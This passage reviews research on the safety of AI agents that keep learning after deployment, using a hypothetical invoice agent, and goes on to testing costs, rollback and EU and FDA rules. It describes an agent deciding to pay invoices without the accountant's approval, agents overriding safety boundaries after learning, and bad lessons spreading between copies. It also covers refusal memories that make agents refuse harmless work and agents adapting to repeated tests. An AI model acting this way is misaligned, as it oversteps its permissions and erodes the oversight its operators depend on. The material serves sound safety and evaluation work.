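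*Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that retraining on harmless agent data can also weaken refusals, and that adding a suitable opening to the model's response restored them. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) compared training methods on 15 aspects of behaviour. Training a model to imitate examples changed its behaviour most, while reinforcement learning with checkable rewards caused much smaller shifts. This is somewhat encouraging for methods like ACuRL. SEAgent used both kinds of training, so its results don't show which one made it less safe.

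Removing bad examples from the training data may not be enough to keep an agent safe. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026), models still became misaligned after researchers filtered out the harmful actions. Training on harmless tool-use data also lowered general safety scores, but misbehaviour in agent tasks followed a different pattern.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) raises an important objection in its study of emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, starts to behave badly on unrelated questions. The models learned the task before they became misaligned, so stopping early avoided much of the problem. With GPT-4o, training in much smaller steps removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance. But a firm that retrains its agent every month has no natural stopping point, and would have to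 check whether small shifts add up.

Subramani and colleagues argue that the problem could grow as agents do more of their learning after release. A developer can choose training tasks carefully, but nobody selects a firm's daily work to teach good values. They compare agents with people who become less honest about their time because they are paid by the hour, or more manipulative because they work in sales. They think the risk is much greater if updates can take the agent arbitrarily far from the tested version and nobody can read what changed. As one remedy, they suggest a little extra training in good character before each daily release.

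Stephanie Chan argues in her keynote *What happens after we solve continual learning?* that many techniques for evaluating and aligning models assume a single static model and don't suit one that keeps changing. She relates the problem to catastrophic forgetting and to the philosopher W. V. Quine's idea of a web of beliefs, in which changing one belief can require changes to others.

### Aims that change on reflection

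An agent might also change what it is trying to achieve. Suppose the firm tells the invoice agent to pay suppliers on time and to wait for the accountant's approval. At the end of a busy month, the agent can't do both. It reasons that approvals exist to keep payments running smoothly, stores this as a principle, and starts paying late invoices without approval.

Subramani and colleagues call this value systematization, a term they take from Richard Ngo. An agent comes to see its values as special cases of something simpler and broader. People do this too. Someone might start with ordinary moral intuitions and end up believing that only total welfare matters. That belief can lead to admirable conclusions, such as concern for animals, or appalling ones, such as that killing people is a good way to end suffering.

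They suggest several things that could prompt such reflection. The agent's goals may conflict, or it may face a situation where human preferences are unclear. A new view of the world could change what seems valuable, as when the philosopher Derek Parfit's theory of personal identity led him to give less priority to his own future. Developers may also encourage reflection. In its constitution for Claude, for example, Anthropic hopes that Claude will examine its values and come to endorse them. A learning agent can keep the conclusions it reaches, which an agent without memory would lose when the session ends.

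Subramani and colleagues acknowledge that several other researchers disagree. Those researchers argue that an agent can think about how to reach a goal without asking whether the goal is worthwhile, and that developers might build agents that don't question their instructions. Subramani and colleagues reply that planning often requires an agent to question smaller goals, and that the agent may come to question larger ones too. This reply is convincing for the invoice agent, which has to interpret the approval rule to do its job. It is less convincing for an agent's most basic values, and they support it with argument and analogy rather than measurements.

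SEABench provides evidence of a milder change. When agents rewrote their own instructions, a specific new rule about what to do "always" or by default often took priority over the original safety instructions. For one model, Kimi K2.5, the share of written reasoning records in which the agent overrode a safety boundary rose from 20.8% to 39.2% after learning. This shows that the agent weighed its rules differently, but not necessarily that its underlying values had changed.

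The change was partly visible in the agent's reasoning, so Das and colleagues' monitor could stop 56 of 79 harmful outputs, while wrongly flagging 11 of 113 safe ones. It did worse when the fault was inside a tool or skill, because the agent's reasoning could look harmless even when the tool or skill caused harm.

### Habits that spread between copies

A firm with several copies of the invoice agent might let them share a memory. If the copy at headquarters stores "small invoices don't need a purchase order", the copies at three subsidiaries could be following the same rule by the next morning. One bad lesson would affect four sets of accounts, and the subsidiaries' accountants would find no mistake at their own offices that explained the problem.

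Subramani and colleagues note that some coding agents already share instruction files while working on the same task. They expect future agents to share larger memories or even weight changes, because it would be inefficient for each copy to learn separately. They worry most about memories that people can't read. But readable files are also risky, because an agent could copy everything it has learned without needing access to its own weights.

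They also draw on Alex Mallen's argument that some values are especially likely to spread. An agent that wants lasting influence has a reason to pass that aim on to later copies, while an agent that habitually skips purchase orders has no reason to pass on the habit. The closest existing cases are indirect. Some chatbot personas have persuaded users to post text online that helps other people bring up the same persona. These cases show that a persona can spread with human help, but not how well it would spread through a firm's shared memory.

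### How learning can make an agent safer

A fixed agent keeps the weaknesses Jones and colleagues found. Many of their harmful cases depended on a limit the user took for granted but the agent did not. An accountant who catches the agent deleting a supplier with unpaid invoices can tell it never to do that again. If the agent stores the correction and retrieves it at the right time, it becomes safer in a way the developer could not have arranged before release.

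Zhao and colleagues found some evidence that remembering refusals helps keep agents safe. They gave agents 50 harmful tasks along with their ordinary work and controlled what the agents remembered of the harmful ones. When the memory contained only completed harmful tasks, the agents kept getting less safe. Including refusals largely prevented this, even when the memory also held completed harmful tasks. But agents that remembered refusals also succeeded less often at harmless work, apparently because they refused too much. For example, an invoice agent that remembers refusing to backdate an invoice might also refuse to correct a mistyped date.

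Better learning can improve both safety and usefulness. In one of Mao and colleagues' tests with OpenClaw, a system managed the stored skills using information about their usefulness but not their safety. Harm in the new session fell from 21.3% to 8.0%, and completed work rose from 53.3% to 72.0%. The effect of learning also varied between agents. Learning made agents more likely to carry out harmful tasks in 17 of the 21 combinations, but with Codex, three of the five learning methods made this slightly less likely.

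Subramani and colleagues add that readable memories would give people another way to monitor an agent. Developers could also correct a mistake soon after it appeared, although a method that teaches skills well may not teach values as well. An honest agent that remembered its past actions could explain them better. A commenter on their post suggests that what an agent chooses to remember may reveal more about its values than its answers do. The accountant could look for a note about approvals before the invoice agent acts on it, if someone has time to read the notes.

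## How to test and approve an agent that keeps changing

A firm that tests its invoice agent in June tests the weights and persistent state the agent has that day, (θ₀, s₀). By September, the accountant is using (θₙ, sₙ). If the agent updates every night, n is around 90, and nobody has tested the version she relies on.

Another gap in testing appears when the vendor replaces the model but the harness keeps the agent's notes. The vendor has tested the new model without the firm's notes, and the firm has tested its notes only with the old model, so neither has tested the two together. If three subsidiaries also have copies that learn separately, the firm has four untested agents.

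Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, point out that ordinary testing assumes a system behaves the same way over time and for every user. Developers make the same assumption when they use those tests to set up monitors. A monitor may later raise alarms about work the agent has since learned to do properly, and miss faults the agent has picked up. In *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, Chan raises the same objection to model cards, the reports in which developers describe a model's tests.

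### The last-mover advantage

Developers usually train a model's abilities first, then train it to refuse harmful requests and follow rules. If the weights are then frozen, safety training is the last thing to change them. In *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, Subramani and colleagues call this a last-mover advantage and argue that continual learning removes it. Samuel Knoche raises a similar concern about alignment research that assumes frozen weights in *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*

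Fazl Barez uses an imaginary coding assistant to explain the problem in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*. The assistant passes its tests by refusing to write malware and producing secure code. But later learning could gradually overwrite its safety training, just as it can overwrite other abilities.

Subramani and colleagues extend the argument to information that developers filter out of the training data. A fixed agent can look up some of this information but can process only a limited amount in one context, whereas a learning agent could study it for months. Filtering what the agent learns later would help, although an attacker could supply the material in small pieces that each look harmless.

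The argument is weaker when only notes change, because the model that reads them still has its safety training. But notes can still make it much less safe, as SE-Agent's stored programming strategies did. The firm can delete all the notes to recover the agent it tested, or delete only the bad ones. If the agent instead learns by changing its weights, restoring an old copy also removes every useful lesson learned since. Subramani and colleagues are cautiously optimistic that tests before release will be enough for agents that learn through text and can't move far from the tested version.

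Developers could instead repeat the safety training after every update, but Chan considers it too expensive to repeat. Subramani and colleagues suggest a brief daily top-up, which would cost less, but they haven't tested whether it would be enough.

### The price of a full retest

Suppose the firm wants 95% confidence that its agent pays an unapproved invoice less than once in 1,000 tasks. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.001, this first falls below 5% at n = 2,995, so the firm needs 2,995 tests with no failures. The table also shows the number of tests and their cost for other failure rates, using the earlier estimate of $1.40 per test invoice.

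| Failure rate to rule out | Tests needed, with no failures | Equivalent days of real work | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 1.5 | $420 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 15 | $4,200 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 150 | $42,000 |

At the middle level, testing all four copies of the agent every night would take about 12,000 invoices and cost $16,800 a night, while the copies process at most 800 real invoices a day between them. For tasks as long as those in *OSWorld 2.0*, at $72 each, testing one copy once would cost about $216,000. Time is less of a problem, because the firm could test one copy in two hours if it ran 128 copies of the software at once, as in ACuRL, and each invoice took five minutes.

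Even an agent with a true failure rate of one in 10,000 would fail about a quarter of these tests. The firm could allow one failed invoice, but it would then need to test about 4,740 invoices for the same confidence. If the grader misses one failure in five, a clean result on 2,995 invoices rules out only failure rates of one in 800 or higher. The calculation applies only to the kinds of invoice in the test.

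A smaller test every night is more practical. Testing 300 invoices a night costs $420 and gives the firm a 26% chance of detecting a one-in-1,000 fault on the first night and a 95% chance within ten nights. By then the agent will have processed 2,000 real invoices and made about two such mistakes. Accumulating results over several nights works only for faults that persist, so last week's results don't show that tonight's version is safe.

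Firms can also retest less when an agent learns through notes. If the harness retrieves a new note only for one supplier, the model's input for other suppliers stays the same, so the firm needs only to retest that supplier's invoices and check that the note hasn't displaced another from the retrieved list. If the model reads the whole playbook every time, or the firm retrains the weights, any update could affect any invoice, so the firm can't limit retesting this way.

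### Approving one version at a time

The firm could run a frozen version of the agent while a separate copy learns, then test the copy once a month and switch to it if it passes. Monthly tests cost about a thirtieth as much as full nightly tests, and the firm can catch a bad lesson before it affects the accounts.

But monthly testing also delays good lessons. If the vendor renames a menu just after the monthly test, the frozen agent will process about 4,200 invoices with the old instructions before the next version replaces it. Subramani and colleagues expect developers to do something similar with agents whose weights can change without limit, keeping the learning agent in-house and releasing snapshots as fast as they can test them. Cursor's five-hour cycle shows that the delay can be short when many customers share one model. For a single firm, it would make sense to let the accountant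 approve simple facts, such as the new menu name, between monthly tests.

### The same safety test throughout the work

To check an agent as it learns, a firm can pause learning, give the agent a fixed set of safety tasks, delete anything it stored during the test and then resume learning. Das and colleagues paused learning before the safety tests in SEABench, and the results differed greatly between models. In the selected tests, the learning agents failed 30.0% of the time with GPT-5.6 Luna and 60.8% with Kimi K2.5. A firm that changes models therefore shouldn't rely on safety results from the old one.

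*SafeCoEvo* (2026) tests safety measures that themselves learn from experience. The agent works through a stream of tasks in a fixed order, and the final tests use four scenarios that never appear in the stream. The paper reports the percentages of unsafe outcomes, tasks completed, and tasks completed safely. The last figure can't be calculated from the other two. An agent that is safe on 90% of tasks and successful on 80% could complete anywhere from 70% to 80% of tasks safely. An agent that refuses everything would appear very safe but complete no tasks safely.

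Chan warns that a learning agent may adapt to a test it meets repeatedly, especially if the results become part of its feedback. The firm can keep some tests in reserve and vary the others. She also suggests metamorphic testing, which changes a detail that shouldn't matter and checks that the behaviour stays the same. For example, a self-driving car should obey traffic laws the same way by day and by night, even after the laws change. Similarly, the invoice agent should wait for approval whether the supplier is new or familiar. Such tests don't need a full answer key, but they cover only rules that someone thought to check. Chan notes that researchers haven't yet applied this method to continual learning and that it probably won't be enough.

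Pacchiardi and colleagues consider it infeasible to test a general-purpose system after every update if the system learns separately for each user. They propose putting copies of the system through many simulated work histories before release and testing them at regular intervals. They would also use the results to train a monitor to forecast how a particular agent's behaviour will change, so that someone could intervene early.

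Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge two serious obstacles. Small differences between agents might grow until forecasts become useless, as happens in weather forecasting. Agents might also settle into several stable patterns of behaviour, some of which never appear in the simulations. Even a hundred good histories can't rule out a danger that a single bad one would reveal. The researchers don't know how common these problems are and recommend testing today's memory systems to find out.

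### Undoing a bad lesson

If the harness saves a dated copy of the notes after each update, the firm can restore an earlier version when something goes wrong. This is quick and easy for the invoice agent, but it doesn't recover money the agent has already paid.

Deleting an old note can also leave behind what the agent derived from it. Suppose the agent stores the note "small invoices don't need approval", uses it to write a skill, and shares that skill with a subsidiary. Deleting the note leaves the agent's and the subsidiary's copies of the skill in use. If the firm has also retrained the model on invoices from the same period, the rule may be in the model's weights too.

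*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 683 papers and found little evidence on repairing such later copies, or on how agents behave once learning resumes after a repair. The paper points out that researchers can demonstrate an attack with one successful example, but must check every place where the bad lesson could become active again to demonstrate a recovery. The invoice agent could also relearn the lesson if the same feedback again rewards it for skipping approvals. A repair should therefore include correcting the feedback and testing the agent again after it has learned for a while.

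The firm also has to find the note that caused a failure. Das and colleagues compare agents with copies that never learned, which traces a failure to an agent's learning as a whole. They say that tracing it to a particular note would require comparing the agent with one that differs only in that note. This is easy when notes are separate files, but it can take many tests if several notes interact.

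### Reading updates before the agent uses them

The accountant could check every note the agent proposes before approving it. If the agent writes one for every ten invoices and each takes her two minutes to check, she will spend 40 minutes a day checking notes. She would probably catch "small invoices don't need approval" because it directly contradicts a rule.

A reviewer could easily miss the problem with a note that is true when the agent writes it. "The manager has approved invoices from this supplier" might refer to one batch in July, but the agent could treat it as permanent permission. Chen and colleagues describe a general problem in which evidence that an update was useful for one task is treated as permission to use it everywhere. A review should therefore check where a note applies and when it expires, as well as whether it is true.

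How well people can review an update depends on how well they understand it. *Angles of attack for continual learning safety*, the next post in the series by Subramani and colleagues, recommends agents that store memories in ordinary language, retrieve them in a way people can follow, and reason openly about how to use them. People should be able to edit any memory and reverse any update. The post suggests using written instructions for the updates that matter most to safety, even if the agent stores other lessons in its weights.

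Code in a skill is harder to check by reading. Das and colleagues' monitor, which examines the agent's reasoning, stopped 90.0% of harmful outputs when the agent had learned through its instructions, 88.9% through memory, but only 54.8% through tools and skills. A reviewer should run new skills on test invoices and inspect what they change. Retrained weights have no readable list of changes, so people have to rely mostly on tests of behaviour.

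### Limiting what the agent can learn

The firm could let the agent store where menus are and how each supplier lays out its invoices, but bar it from storing anything about approvals, payment limits or bank details. A filter would have to enforce this, and it would make mistakes. For example, it might allow "Approvals for this supplier always arrive late", which looks like a fact but could encourage the agent to pay without waiting.

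Permissions in the accounting package are the most reliable protection here for rules that software can enforce. If the agent's account can't release a payment until the accountant approves it, no note or weight update can change that. The firm would then need tests mainly for harms that the package still allows, such as entering the wrong amount. Permissions can't settle matters of judgement, though, such as which private details belong in an email.

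Pacchiardi and colleagues propose another kind of limit, on how much the agent can learn. One version stops the agent from accumulating experience past the point where forecasts are reliable. Another pauses or reverses learning when a monitor can no longer predict the agent's behaviour.

Such limits could make agents less capable. *Angles of attack for continual learning safety* cites Steven Byrnes, who argues that open-ended learning, such as inventing new fields of research, requires changing the weights. Even if he is right, an invoice agent doesn't need to invent new fields, and it may be able to learn most of what it needs through notes that the firm can read and restrict.

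### Planned changes under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act covers systems that keep learning, since Article 3 defines an AI system as one that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". Its main rules on learning apply to high-risk systems. Before these systems go on the market, they must pass a conformity assessment, which checks them against the Act's requirements.

A system needs another assessment after a "substantial modification", which Article 3(23) defines as a change that the original assessment didn't plan for and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Article 43(4) exempts changes that result from learning if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. *Recital 128*, in the version the European Commission publishes, repeats this exemption and adds that the provider must also have assessed the changes.

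A provider can't list every note an agent will write, but it could specify the kinds of lesson the agent may store, the tests each lesson must pass and the limits on the agent's behaviour. This gives providers a legal reason to restrict learning. A lesson outside these specifications would require a new assessment only if it also affected compliance or changed the agent's purpose.

Article 15(4) deals with feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. For example, an agent might shortlist job applicants and learn from how well those who are hired do at work. If it unfairly rejects a group of applicants, it never receives evidence that they would have done well. Providers must eliminate or reduce this risk as far as possible and address any loops that remain.

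Ordinary invoice entry normally falls outside these rules. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses. Those most relevant to offices include selecting job applicants, deciding on promotion or dismissal, monitoring workers' performance and judging people's creditworthiness. Some systems that only do narrow preparatory tasks are exempt, but not if they profile people. If the firm started using its invoice agent to rate employees by their expense claims, this could make the agent high-risk and give the firm a provider's duties.

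The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the requirements for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027 and for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. Article 43 was not postponed, but an assessment has little to check until the requirements apply. Systems already on the market by the relevant date come under the rules only if their designs later change significantly, and the provision doesn't specify whether learning counts as a change in design. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

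Measuring how much a system has changed would help regulators apply such rules. The EU's Joint Research Centre discusses two approaches for general-purpose models. One compares the model's abilities or individual answers before and after a modification, and the other uses indirect measures of the modification process. A firm could make a similar comparison by giving its agent the same 500 invoices before and after an update and counting the results that differ. Someone would still have to decide whether the changes were safe.

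### Change plans for medical software

The US Food and Drug Administration has a more detailed procedure for medical devices. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application. Once the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without submitting a new application for each one.

Under guidance the agency finalised in December 2024, a plan for AI software should describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. For example, a plan might allow a program that detects tumours to retrain on scans from a new type of scanner, provided its accuracy on a fixed set of scans doesn't fall. A change the plan doesn't cover may need a new application.

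These rules don't cover office agents, but a firm could borrow the format. Its plan might let the invoice agent learn menu names and supplier layouts, require a test on 300 invoices after each update, and restore the agent's previous notes if it pays anything without approval. The plan would work less well for lessons nobody expected. The firm could set those aside for the accountant to review, but the agent would then learn them more slowly.
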